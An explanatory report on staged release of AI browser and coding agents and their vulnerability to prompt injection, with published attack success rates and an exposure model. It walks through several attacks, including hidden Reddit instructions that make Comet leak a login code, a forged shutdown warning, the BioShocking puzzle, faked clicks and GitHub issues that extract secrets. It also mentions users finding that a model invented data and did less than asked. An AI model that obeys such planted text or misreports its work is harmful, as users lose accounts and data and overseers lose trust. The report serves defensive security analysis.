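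Safeguards reduced the success rate of prompt injection attacks to 11.2%. They included new standing instructions on handling sensitive data and a block on categories of website such as financial services. All of these tests used an autonomous mode. By default, the extension asked for approval before it made a purchase, published something or shared personal data. Pilot users who kept that setting and read the requests before approving them therefore had a protection that the figures don't reflect.

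One attack in nine still worked. Willison called this a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the risk. Anthropic also considered the rate too high for a wide release and wanted it much closer to zero first.

Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November and published results from a stronger test. An automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. It succeeded in 1.4% of its attacks against Claude Opus 4.5, the company's new model, with improved safeguards. Anthropic warned that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk, but said the improvements had informed its decision to widen access.

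### Why the published rates don't form a series

The company has since published another set of figures, in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. (A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model.)

| Date | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment, Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
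| July 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks in 129 environments, 10 attempts each, Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |

Anthropic changed the test each time, and a success rate depends on how hard the chosen attacks are to resist, so the fall from 11.2% to zero in the last column may not reflect steady progress. In August the company also tried four kinds of attack that exist only in browsers, such as instructions in a tab's title or in hidden form fields. New safeguards reduced the success rate of those attacks from 35.7% to 0%, while more than a tenth of the attacks in the main test still worked.

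Anthropic also ran the 2026 test in a different product, Claude Cowork, which can use a browser. "With safeguards" there means auto mode, the company's strongest protection, which has one layer that checks incoming material for injections and another that blocks dangerous actions. The figures without safeguards describe a set-up that no customer uses, because Cowork always has at least the first layer.

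The success rate of prompt injection against Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, varied widely by test. On a benchmark of attacks collected in a Gray Swan competition, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded. In tests without safeguards, adaptive attackers succeeded in 7.03% of attempts when the model was writing code and 7.14% when it was operating a computer through the screen. In the browser test, the figure was 31.5%. VentureBeat points out that other developers don't break down their results this way, which makes it hard to compare their products with Anthropic's.

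The success rate also depends on whether a test counts attempts or scenarios. Against Opus 5, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, but in 11 of the 129 scenarios (8.5%), at least one of the ten attempts did. For Opus 4.8, at least one attempt succeeded in 81 scenarios (63%). The scenario rate matters more when an attacker can try again, for example by sending a second or third email.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took the zero in the last row as a sign that the problem might be solved. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,290 attempts would exclude a success rate above about 0.23% if the attempts were independent. But the ten attempts in each environment are alike, and counting each environment only once raises the bound to 2.3%. Neither figure covers kinds of attack that the red-teamers didn't try. On the other hand, Anthropic notes that real attackers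 usually don't know the exact set-up they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt, so the test may be harder on the model than real use. When the card came out, Anthropic was still setting up the bug bounty in which outsiders would attack the model.

Newer models have performed at roughly this level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. In October, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick tasks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a computer through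 the screen.

### Better models or better safeguards?

In the November test, Anthropic ran the same attacker against old and new models with old and new safeguards, which allows a fair comparison over time.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards from the August launch | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 cut the attack success rate by a factor of about 1.4 with either set of safeguards. Replacing the August safeguards with the improved ones cut it by a factor of more than five for both models. Most of the fall from 10.7% to 1.4% therefore came from the safeguards. The August safeguards did very little against this attacker, especially with Opus 4.5, although they had halved the success rate in the company's earlier test.

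The 2026 figures support the same conclusion. Without added safeguards, about 30% of the browser attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and about 30% against Mythos 5, a more capable model, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5. With auto mode, attackers succeeded once in 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 and never against the other two. A company that switches models can unknowingly make its agent much easier to deceive, unless it repeats the test or has safeguards that don't depend on the model.

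It is unclear how much of this Anthropic learned from its thousand pilot users. In August, the company hoped they would uncover attacks that its own tests lacked. Its November post instead credits training that exposed the model to injections on simulated web pages, better classifiers, and human red-teamers. The post describes no attack that a pilot user encountered, though the company may have used such cases without mentioning them.

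Feedback on Opus 5 gives an idea of what early users notice. Before releasing the model, Anthropic shared versions of it with outside users and reviewed their comments on its character and alignment (how far it acts as people intend). The users complained that the model made confident claims and then withdrew them, invented data, thought too long and did less than they had asked. These complaints are useful, but none of them were about prompt injection.

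### Comet's audit and Brave's report

Perplexity had the security company Trail of Bits attack its Comet browser in April 2025, before launch. The company's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the work. The auditors mapped how data could travel between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, then wrote web pages to exploit those routes. Each page aimed to steal the user's Gmail messages when the user asked the agent for a summary.

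One page claimed to check for automated visitors and told the agent to open a second page and copy all its text as proof. The second page redirected to Gmail, and the agent submitted the emails. Another page contained a forged message in which the user said they had asked for a summary of the wrong page and authorised the agent to share personal information. A forged warning that the agent might be shut down worked only with the spelling mistakes the auditors had made by accident. When they corrected the mistakes, the agent recognised the fraud, so a developer that tested only the corrected version would have concluded that its product was safe.

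Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. But on 25 July, the month Comet came out, researchers at Brave found another way from a summary to the user's Gmail. Brave makes a rival browser and was developing an agent of its own. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, explain the attack:

1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit and hides instructions behind a spoiler tag.
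2. A user opens the page and asks Comet to summarise it.
3. The agent finds the user's email address in her Perplexity account and uses it to request a one-time login code.
4. It opens Gmail, where the user is logged in, and reads the code.
5. It posts the address and the code in reply to the attacker's comment, which allows the attacker to take over her Perplexity account.

The attacker didn't need a website. The pages in the audit had used the same basic method three months earlier, so the repairs may have blocked the auditors' examples without fixing the underlying weakness. Perplexity may instead have fixed the weakness and then reintroduced it with a later change.

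The repair after Brave's report wasn't straightforward either. Perplexity installed a first fix within two days, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. On 13 August, 19 days after the report, the attack no longer seemed to work. After publishing its findings on 20 August, Brave tested further, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported it again.

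On 1 October Brave reported a new way to inject prompts into Comet. Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it, and the agent obeyed text in the image that people could hardly see, such as faint blue letters on a yellow background. Chaikin and Sahib described this flaw and a similar one in Fellou, another AI browser, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published on 21 October. They concluded that the problem affected the whole product category. As a competitor, Brave has an interest in saying so, but it published demonstrations and said its own plans would also need better protection. PPC Land reports that several organisations disclosed serious vulnerabilities in Comet between August and October.

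Comet's restricted stage did have one advantage over Anthropic's pilot, because anyone willing to pay could examine the browser. The price limited the number of users without keeping researchers out, and Brave found the first flaw while the number of possible victims was still fairly small. But Perplexity's repair was incomplete, and follow-up findings show that the company hadn't solved the general problem of prompt injection by October.

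### Atlas's first months

OpenAI gave researchers and attackers access to Atlas at the same time as everyone else. In October, people shared prompt injections on social media. A report from the same month, cited by University of Washington computer scientists Roesner and Kohlbrenner, showed that fake web addresses could make the browser carry out hidden commands. Users were exposed to each flaw these people found until OpenAI fixed it.

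According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. That month it retrained its agent against its automated attacker, which shows that a developer can also improve a product's safeguards after release. But OpenAI gave no attack success rates, so it is unclear whether Atlas was easier or harder to attack at its launch than Claude for Chrome was during its pilot.

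### A study of seven agentic browsers

A test by outsiders partly makes up for this lack of comparable figures. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined what an injection could achieve if it succeeded. They looked at seven products in late January and early February 2026, including all three described here.

The same-origin policy is a browser rule that stops one website from reading another, so a criminal's page in one tab can't read the user's bank page in another. The rule also applies when one site appears in a frame inside another, as an advertisement does on a webmail page. An agent can break this separation because it may read both the advertisement and the email. Suppose the advertisement contains a hidden instruction to put a summary of everything on the page into a form that is submitted automatically to the advertiser. If the user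 asks for a summary and the agent obeys the instruction, the advertiser receives the contents of her email.

The researchers built test pages and found that four agents could read frames from other sites: Atlas in agent mode, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini. They then tried a very simple injection, asking each agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas obeyed, and the researchers carried out the complete theft on their test pages. The other three refused, in some cases explaining that they don't follow instructions in web content.

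This is the only result in which the two products released in stages did better than Atlas, and it is weak evidence for staging. The researchers weren't trying to develop good injections, and they stress that a more sophisticated one might have worked on the other products. They tested each agent's defences as they stood months after its launch. The refusals also came from the models' training, which a developer can improve with or without a pilot.

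Despite its cautious release, Claude for Chrome had the most dangerous abilities of the seven in some respects. It could run its own code inside any page, which no other could, and like Atlas in agent mode, it could read passwords that appear on the screen only as dots. A successful injection could therefore have done more. The least risky product was Firefox's AI mode, which could only receive text from the page and couldn't act on the page. In this study, what an agent was allowed to do explained more of the risk than how its developer had released it.

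The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, and Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that the browsers "aren't ready for the public". Google, Microsoft and Brave responded constructively to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't reply. The paper says Perplexity hadn't replied either, while the university's later article says the company declined the report.

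### One attack on six products

In June 2026 the security company LayerX published an attack that worked on all six products it tested. LayerX named the attack BioShocking, after a video game whose hero believes in a false reality. The user asks her agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, until the agent accepts that normal rules don't apply. The last task is to copy text from another page, which redirects to a private code repository where the user is logged in. In the test, the agents copied login credentials from the repository and gave them to the attacker.

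Atlas, Comet, Claude for Chrome, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma all failed LayerX's test. LayerX, which sells protection for browsers, reports that the attack worked but not how often, so the test can't show that the products were equally weak. It does show that neither Anthropic's pilot nor Comet's audit had prepared those two products for this kind of attack.

The companies' responses had no obvious connection to how they released their products. OpenAI fixed the flaw in Atlas. Perplexity closed the report, according to LayerX, and Anthropic's patch failed. The other three companies didn't answer.

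LayerX reported the flaw to the other five companies in October 2025 but to Anthropic only on 26 January 2026. In October, Claude for Chrome was still a research preview, and by January anyone with a paid Claude plan could install it. The researchers don't explain the delay, but it is consistent with a closed pilot keeping independent researchers away.

### Flaws in the Claude extension after its wide release

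Other outsiders began to find flaws in Claude for Chrome once it was widely available. In early 2026, the security company Koi showed that a malicious website could silently send instructions to the extension without the user clicking anything. Anthropic fixed the flaw. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that the Chrome Web Store listed more than 3 million users for the extension at the time of the disclosure.

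In late April LayerX found another flaw, ClaudeBleed. The extension trusted any code that ran on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, without checking where the code came from. Another extension in the same browser could therefore give Claude orders, even without special permissions. According to the newsletter aicentral, the researchers used the flaw to share a file marked "Top Secret" from Google Drive, summarise private emails and delete the evidence. Anthropic released a patch on 6 May, but LayerX found it incomplete.

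As part of its response, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, where before they could send Claude any text they liked. Three of these tasks read the user's email, calendar, or latest document and its comments. The extension started a task when a certain button on claude.ai was clicked, but it didn't check that a person had clicked it. The security company Manifold showed that six lines of code could fake the click.

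Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high by default, because the user still has to approve the task, and as critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", which lets the task run silently. An attacker could also turn off the approval step by exploiting a related weakness, a setting in the URL of the extension's side panel, but would need another flaw to reach it.

According to The Hacker News (2026), Manifold reported both problems on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day. Anthropic closed the report on fake clicks because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, and it closed the other because only the extension could change the setting. By 9 June it had marked its internal ClaudeBleed report as resolved. But the relevant code had not changed by 7 July, eight versions after the one Manifold had examined. There was still no patch on 14 July,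 54 days after the report, although the researchers said that one line of code would reject fake clicks.

The attack worked with any Claude model the user chose because the fault was in the extension, so the success rates in Anthropic's system cards don't measure this flaw. A model that ignores every hidden instruction on a web page will still carry out a task that its own extension presents as the user's request. The 2025 pilot users couldn't have found this version of the flaw because the nine-task limit was only introduced with the May 2026 repairs.

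### What staging changed

Staging reduced the number of people exposed to the early version of Claude for Chrome. Anthropic kept it in a research preview for about three months, beginning with a thousand subscribers, while roughly one attack in ten still succeeded. If the company had opened the extension to everyone in August, all of its users would have had that version until the improved safeguards arrived. Anthropic also used the delay well, since it widened access after its own tests had improved. Comet's price and invitations probably limited exposure too, but Perplexity hasn't published the number of early users or a target attack success rate for admitting more.

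There is much less evidence that staging lowered the attack success rate. Anthropic lowered the rate for Claude for Chrome mainly by improving the safeguards. A small pilot gave its engineers time to do this before many people depended on the product, but they could have done the same work in those three months with no outside users, and the public would have been just as safe.

Comparing different companies' browser agents doesn't isolate the effect of staged release, because their models differ so much in how well they resist injection. On the Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 5 system card, attackers had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and it tested models rather than finished browsers. Still, if Claude for Chrome proved more resistant to injection than Atlas today, its model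 would be a more likely explanation than its 2025 trial with a thousand subscribers.

The benefit of the pilot was also temporary. The success rate of attacks in Anthropic's test fell by a factor of about eight between August and November 2025, but the number of users had grown by a factor of three thousand by the time of Koi's disclosure in 2026. Koi, LayerX and Manifold found flaws in the extension when it was already in general use among paying customers, as Brave had done with Comet on a smaller scale. Anthropic could have had outside researchers examine the extension during the pilot, when a slow repair would have left far fewer people at risk.

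## How does the timing of a beta change the harm a flaw can do?

A closed beta puts few people at risk while engineers repair a flaw, but a small group takes longer to find it. A simple model can show which effect matters more.

### A model of exposure

The numbers in this model are illustrative. Suppose users discover a certain flaw on average once per million user-days, whatever the size of the group. A thousand users take 1,000 days to accumulate a million user-days, while two million users take half a day. Engineers then need ten days to fix the flaw, during which people keep using the product.

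| Users | Average time to discovery | User-days before discovery | User-days during the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 days | 1 million | 10,000 | 1.01 million |
| 10,000 | 100 days | 1 million | 100,000 | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | 10 days | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| 2 million | Half a day | 1 million | 20 million | 21 million |

If d is the chance of discovery per user-day, N the number of users and R the length of the repair in days, the expected exposure in user-days is 1/d + N × R. The first term doesn't depend on N, because doubling the number of users halves the expected time to discovery while doubling the number of people at risk each day. The second term grows with every new user.

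Suppose the flaw hurts someone once per 100,000 user-days and one victim in ten reports it. On average, ten people will be harmed by the time the company hears of the flaw, whatever the size of the group. During the repair, the group of a thousand users will probably have no further victims, while the group of two million will have about 200 more.

But nobody runs a closed beta for 1,000 days. In thirty days, a thousand testers accumulate 30,000 user-days, so they have a 3% chance of finding the flaw. In the other 97% of cases, it survives until launch, and the two million customers are as exposed as they would have been without a beta. The expected total exposure falls only from 21 million user-days to about 20.4 million.

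An intermediate stage with 100,000 users for a month gives the company a 95% chance of finding the flaw before it admits everyone else. The expected exposure, including the 5% of cases in which the flaw gets through, is about 3 million user-days, a seventh of what an immediate launch would cause. A thousand users would be too few to find a flaw this rare in time, and starting with two million would leave too many people exposed while the company repaired it.

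A company can also shorten the time users are at risk by switching off the affected feature, as Meta did with Muse's shared conversations. If it does so within an hour of discovering the flaw, two million users add about 83,000 user-days of exposure instead of 20 million. That removes most of the disadvantage of a large launch, provided the company immediately recognises that the report is serious and is willing to take the feature away from everyone.

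Recruiting attackers reduces exposure more than either measure because it speeds up discovery without adding users. Suppose fifty attackers join the thousand testers, and a day of an attacker's work is as likely to reveal the flaw as 2,000 days of ordinary use. They find it in about ten days. The testers accumulate 10,000 user-days in that time and another 10,000 during the repair. The total of 20,000 is about a thousandth of the exposure from an immediate launch. The factor of 2,000 is invented, but the true factor for prompt injection is probably higher, since ordinary testers hardly ever send an agent hostile text.

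### When attackers follow the users

In the model so far, each user-day is equally dangerous. That is reasonable for accidents, but criminals gain more from attacking a product that many people use, so more of them will find it worth attacking. If the number of attackers and the number of victims each attacker can reach both grow in proportion to the number of users, total harm grows with the square of the number of users. Each user's risk grows in proportion to the number of users.

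A closed beta can look safe only because attackers haven't arrived yet. Suppose that attacks hit one user in 10,000 each day when a product has two million users, or 200 people a day, and that the risk to each user is 2,000 times lower, or one in 20 million, when it has a thousand. A thirty-day beta with a thousand users then has a 0.15% chance of including a single victim. At the post-launch risk per user, that chance would be 95%.

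Fixed costs make the change more abrupt. If an attack costs $20,000 to develop and earns ten cents per user, it is profitable only when the product has more than 200,000 users. Below that number there may be no attacks, and extending the beta from a month to a year won't produce any. The threshold falls when criminals can reuse an attack they wrote for another product.

Popular products attract researchers as well as criminals, so a flaw in one may be found sooner than assumed in the model. The extra attention reduces harm only if researchers find the flaw before criminals do and the company fixes it in time.

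### The quiet period after a release

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) measured how long after release conventional software goes before its first vulnerability becomes public. The study used release dates for 700 versions of 38 popular products, including operating systems, browsers and web servers, and more than 30,000 vulnerabilities made public between January 1999 and January 2008. For each version, it compared the wait for the first vulnerability with the wait between the first and the second. Ordinary bugs are found fastest right after a release, when the easy ones are still there. If vulnerabilities followed the same pattern, the first wait would be shorter.

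In 431 of the 700 versions (62%), the wait from release to the first published vulnerability was longer than the wait from the first to the second. Clark and colleagues call this the honeymoon effect. The median version went 110 days without a published vulnerability. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54 overall and 1.8 for major releases.

The effect is moderate. If vulnerabilities appeared at random and at a constant rate, the first wait would be the longer one about half the time and the median ratio would be 1. The quiet period varied from one day to more than three years. Some versions were released with a vulnerability that was already public, so they had no quiet period. Including them lowers the median wait to 83 days and the ratio to 1.0.

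The first vulnerability found was seldom an easy one to find. In 77% of cases it also affected an earlier version, where everyone had missed it. The ratio was almost twice as high when the vulnerability was new to the version as when it came from older code. Clark and colleagues conclude that attackers need time to learn a system, and less time when they already know the code. Windows XP fits this explanation, with 28 vulnerabilities in its first year and 119 in a year about six years after its release.

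The study suggests several reasons why later discoveries come faster. The second flaw may resemble the first, the tools that found one may find another, or the first discovery may signal to other attackers that the product is weak. Only the last reason concerns how attackers choose their targets, and the study didn't count users, so it can't show that attackers were waiting for the product to have more users. It does support the claim that a lack of early discoveries is poor evidence of security.

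A two-month closed beta is shorter than the median quiet period of products that anyone could buy or download and take apart, so a company should expect no reports of flaws from it. Recent agents may have an even shorter quiet period after a public launch, since outsiders broke Comet and Atlas in the month each came out. The attacks used an existing method on new products, which is consistent with the idea that familiarity matters more than the age of the product.

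### Do old flaws run out?

If a product has a limited number of flaws, a company could in principle wait until most have surfaced. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They searched the history of the source code to find when each of 140 vulnerabilities, reported over seven and a half years, had entered the code.

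Of these, 87 (62%) were already present in the first version studied. Reports of those old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and a statistical model estimated that people had found about two thirds of them by the end. But discovery was slow. It took 2.6 years to find half of the known old vulnerabilities, and the true figure must be higher because this one leaves out those still undiscovered.

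This answered Rescorla's more pessimistic paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which had found that the data couldn't exclude a constant rate of discovery over long periods. If the rate was constant, finding and patching holes might bring little improvement. Ozment and Schechter had better records of when each vulnerability began, but neither study could measure how hard people were looking, so a fall in reports could mean either that fewer flaws remained or that researchers had lost interest.

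Later data mostly favour the optimists. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the analysis to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure with age, but the developers' newer code wasn't necessarily safer than their older code. On average, flaws lasted less time in Firefox than in OpenBSD. Shi and colleagues suggest that Firefox's multiple beta versions may be one reason, but they don't separate the effect of the betas from that of a larger developer community and a mature bug-tracking system.

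OpenBSD could reduce its stock of vulnerabilities because much of its code stayed the same. At least 61% of the code in the last version studied had not changed since the first, seven and a half years earlier. Applications that change more may gain vulnerabilities over time. SoS-VO's *Apps Gain More Security Flaws as They Get Older* summarises data from Veracode, a company that sells security tests, in which 32% of applications had vulnerabilities at their first scan and nearly 70% had at least one after five years in use. Because agents change so often, a longer wait before launch helps mainly with flaws in the parts that don't change.

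### Researchers and criminals in Chromium and Firefox

Browsers are the closest parallel to a beta that runs beside a finished product. Google and Mozilla publish development versions, used mainly by testers and researchers, and stable versions for everyone else. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, analysed 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the basis of Google Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox.

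| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers who reported flaws | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Flaws that a second person found independently | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Average time to repair | 81 days | 12 days | 74 days | 103 days |

Outside researchers preferred the versions with many users, by more than six to one in Chromium. Atefi and colleagues found no evidence that the two companies paid more for flaws in stable versions. They also identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used against real targets. Attackers favored stable versions even more than outside researchers did. All of the Chromium flaws they used and 89% of the Firefox flaws affected stable versions, compared with 79% and 58% of the flaws that outside researchers reported.

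This is the best evidence here that attackers target the versions with the most users, because it compares versions of the same product over the same years. The evidence is still weak, because it covers only 55 exploited flaws, and an attack on a development version would hurt few people and might go unnoticed. A flaw in a stable version also stays in use longer, which gives attackers more time to exploit it.

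The findings on what a limited testing stage can do are more encouraging. Although far fewer outsiders examined the development versions than the stable ones, second discoveries of the same flaw were not proportionally rarer, and in Firefox they were more common. Atefi and colleagues infer that flaws in development versions are easier to find and that people remove many of the easy ones at that stage. Second discoveries clustered in the first days after the original report and then became infrequent. Only a limited number of flaws seem to be quick to find, and others may stay hidden for a long time. The researchers recommend giving bounty hunters a reason to spend more time on development versions.

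The exposure model's ten-day repair time doesn't hold at every stage. Chromium's developers fixed flaws in development versions more than six times as fast as flaws in stable versions, while Firefox's developers took longer to fix flaws in development versions than in stable ones. A company may well postpone a repair when only testers are at risk. Even so, a thousand testers exposed for 103 days add 103,000 user-days of exposure, far fewer than the 20 million added by two million customers exposed for ten days.

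### The case for selling first and fixing later

Delaying a release to improve a product also makes customers wait for it. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents an economic model of the choice between releasing early and waiting. A carmaker that discovers a fault has to repair every car, so the cost grows with the number sold. A software company writes a patch once and can copy it to any number of customers for almost nothing. The repair cost per customer therefore falls as the market grows, which gives a company with a large market a reason to release early with more bugs and invest in patches afterwards.

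In the version published in 2006, *Sell First, Fix Later* concludes that a software monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. This is probably because the monopolist doesn't collect all the value customers would get from having the product sooner. The 2003 version adds competition between two firms. The firm that offers customers greater value then enters the market earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and spends more on patches to compensate.

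Most agents run on their developer's servers. In the model in *Patching the Cloud* (2015), a vendor that hosts its software does best by releasing it earlier and with more defects than a vendor whose customers run it themselves, and by fixing a smaller share of those defects. This holds even though the hosting vendor bears more of the cost when the software fails.

Suppose an agent is worth a dollar a day to each of two million people, so a thirty-day delay costs them $60 million. If the flaws that a longer test would find cause $20,000 of damage a day until engineers repair them ten days later, the delay prevents $200,000 of damage and costs 300 times that much. It makes sense only as insurance against a much larger loss. If a thief could use one flaw to take $5,000 from 2% of the users, the loss would be $200 million, and a delay certain to prevent it would be worth the cost if the chance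 of the theft were above 30%. A month of testing by hired attackers is easier to justify than a month of ordinary use because it is more likely to find a flaw that serious.

Delay can also do harm that such calculations leave out. People who want an agent may not wait for the careful company's product, and the one they install instead may be worse.

The argument for early release assumes that a patch can repair the harm a flaw causes, and with agents it often can't. If a word processor crashes, the user loses an afternoon, and a patch stops it from happening again. But a patch can't recover a payment an agent has made or unsend the emails it sent to a stranger. When the damage is permanent, an easy fix only limits how many more people are harmed.

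Some of the losses also fall on people who didn't choose the product. A customer may accept some risk to her own calendar to get the agent a month earlier, but a colleague whose confidential message the agent leaks gains nothing from the early release. The company has little financial reason to consider the colleague's loss when it sets the release date, unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

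Because of attacks, a larger market also doesn't reliably make patching more beneficial. In the economic model, a large market spreads the fixed cost of a repair over more customers. But it also makes the product worth attacking, and one working attack can reach many customers before the company knows anything is wrong. With a bigger launch, more of the damage can happen before the first patch. Sometimes there is no patch, or it doesn't reach the people who need it.

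### Flaws that a repair removes and flaws it makes rarer

A developer can remove some weaknesses by changing the software on its servers. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described one in Anthropic's Claude chatbot. To prevent data theft by prompt injection, Anthropic allowed Claude to open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so an attacker couldn't make it put private facts into an address of his own. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site with a link for every letter and told Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out the user's name. The order in which Claude followed the links revealed the name, and the same method revealed the user's home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw by removing Claude's ability to follow such links, so no page can make Claude do this now, however it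 is worded.

A developer can make some weaknesses rarer but can't eliminate them, for example by training a model to ignore more of the hostile instructions it reads. In the exposure model, users remain exposed after this kind of repair. If it stops nine attacks in ten, two million users suffer as much harm over the next hundred days as they did during the ten-day repair. If harm grows with the square of the installed base, the product needs only about 3.2 times as many users to bring total harm back to its level before the repair. Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

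A beta is worth more when the company can remove the flaws that testers find, because customers then never encounter them. If the company can only reduce a flaw, customers will still encounter it, but less often, and the company has to decide how many customers it is willing to expose to it.

### Repeated repairs to Claude Code Action

Real cases don't always fit into one category. Claude Code Action is a package that lets Anthropic's coding agent work automatically in a software project on GitHub. When someone files a bug report or proposes a change, the agent can read the text, run commands and post a reply. In a public project, anyone can write that text, and the machine running the agent may hold the project's passwords and access keys.

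According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, Anthropic learned on 12 January 2026 of a way to bypass the check on who may give the agent work, and fixed it in four days. Reports of related problems arrived the next day, and repairs continued through April. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that the researcher, known as RyotaK, says he has found about 50 separate ways to bypass the permission system of Claude Code, the underlying agent.

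Microsoft (2026) found another flaw. Anthropic had kept secrets away from the commands the agent ran, but had not given the agent's file-reading tool the same protection, so the tool could open a system file containing the project's Anthropic access key. trackr.live dates the report to 29 April and the repair to 5 May. Microsoft had begun its research after noticing prompt injection attempts in public projects, so by then researchers were not the only people looking for such flaws.

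In July, Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* described an attack by Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee. It began with a tidy bug report. The agent took commands from the report, its safety checks approved them as harmless, and it published their output in the discussion. Each decision was reasonable by itself, but together they let the attacker read the project's secrets. Meged reported the problem, Anthropic fixed it, and he used the fix to see where to try next. This went on for several rounds, and Anthropic paid him a bounty in each. In the last round, he recovered secrets through a channel that all the earlier fixes had left open and that left nothing in the logs.

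Each repair closed the hole Meged had reported. He thinks the trouble is that the software decides early that a command or a website is safe, and later stages rely on that decision when it no longer holds. He recommends checking again when the result is used. Without such a change, he says, "each fix just moves the boundary to the next surface". He found the same pattern in coding agents from Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reported in August that a single untrusted GitHub issue could be enough to compromise a project's automated work.

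Anthropic could fix each hole in this series, but the weakness they shared remained after every repair. The four or six days it needed for a fix are therefore a poor measure of how long its customers were at risk. In the exposure model, each new hole adds another period of discovery and repair, and customers are exposed throughout. These rounds of discovery and repair would have done far less harm before wide release, in a project set up for the purpose with worthless passwords as bait. A company would have to plan for many rounds, though, because most of the problem would have remained after Anthropic repaired the first hole.

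### OpenClaw's three weeks

OpenClaw is an example of a product that reached a large number of users with hardly any limited testing first. It is an open-source personal agent, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, that people run on their own machines. Users instruct it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and it can send emails, manage files and run commands. Admin By Request's *OpenClaw Went from Viral AI Agent to Security Crisis* reports that GitHub users gave the project 25,000 stars, a mark of approval, in a single day in the last week of January 2026.

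Many people set up the agent so that anyone on the internet could reach it. Censys, which scans the internet, saw the number of reachable copies rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, according to the security company Adversa AI. Admin By Request puts the number at over 135,000 by mid-February, many of them with no login. CyberDesserts' *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) reports 63,070 live copies in March. The counts come from different scans at different times, and a reachable copy hasn't necessarily been broken into.

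When the number of copies grows this quickly, a flaw can do more harm while engineers are still repairing it. A rise from 1,000 to 21,000 copies in a week means the number doubles about every 1.6 days. If a ten-day repair began at 1,000 copies and this growth continued, the copies would accumulate about 175,000 days of exposure, compared with 10,000 if the number stayed at 1,000.

Criminals responded within days. OpenClaw users can extend the agent with add-ons called skills, which they download from a public registry, ClawHub. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. The skills were disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media, and their instructions tricked people into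 installing malware. CyberDesserts later counted more than 1,184, and cites audits in which about one package in twelve was malicious. The timing is consistent with the idea that attackers target products with many users, although nobody has shown how many malicious skills there were before the agent became famous.

The developers quickly repaired the conventional flaws. One of them let an attacker take control of a copy if its user clicked a link, even when the user had closed the agent off from the internet, because the attack went through the user's own browser. Securonix, a security company, writes that the developers fixed this and two other serious flaws on 30 January. But they couldn't install the new version on other people's machines. Securonix cites an analysis in which 78% of the reachable copies were still running versions from before the repairs. People who leave an agent open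 to the internet are probably worse than average at updating it, so the share among all users may have been lower. In the exposure model, the repair time never ended for users who didn't update.

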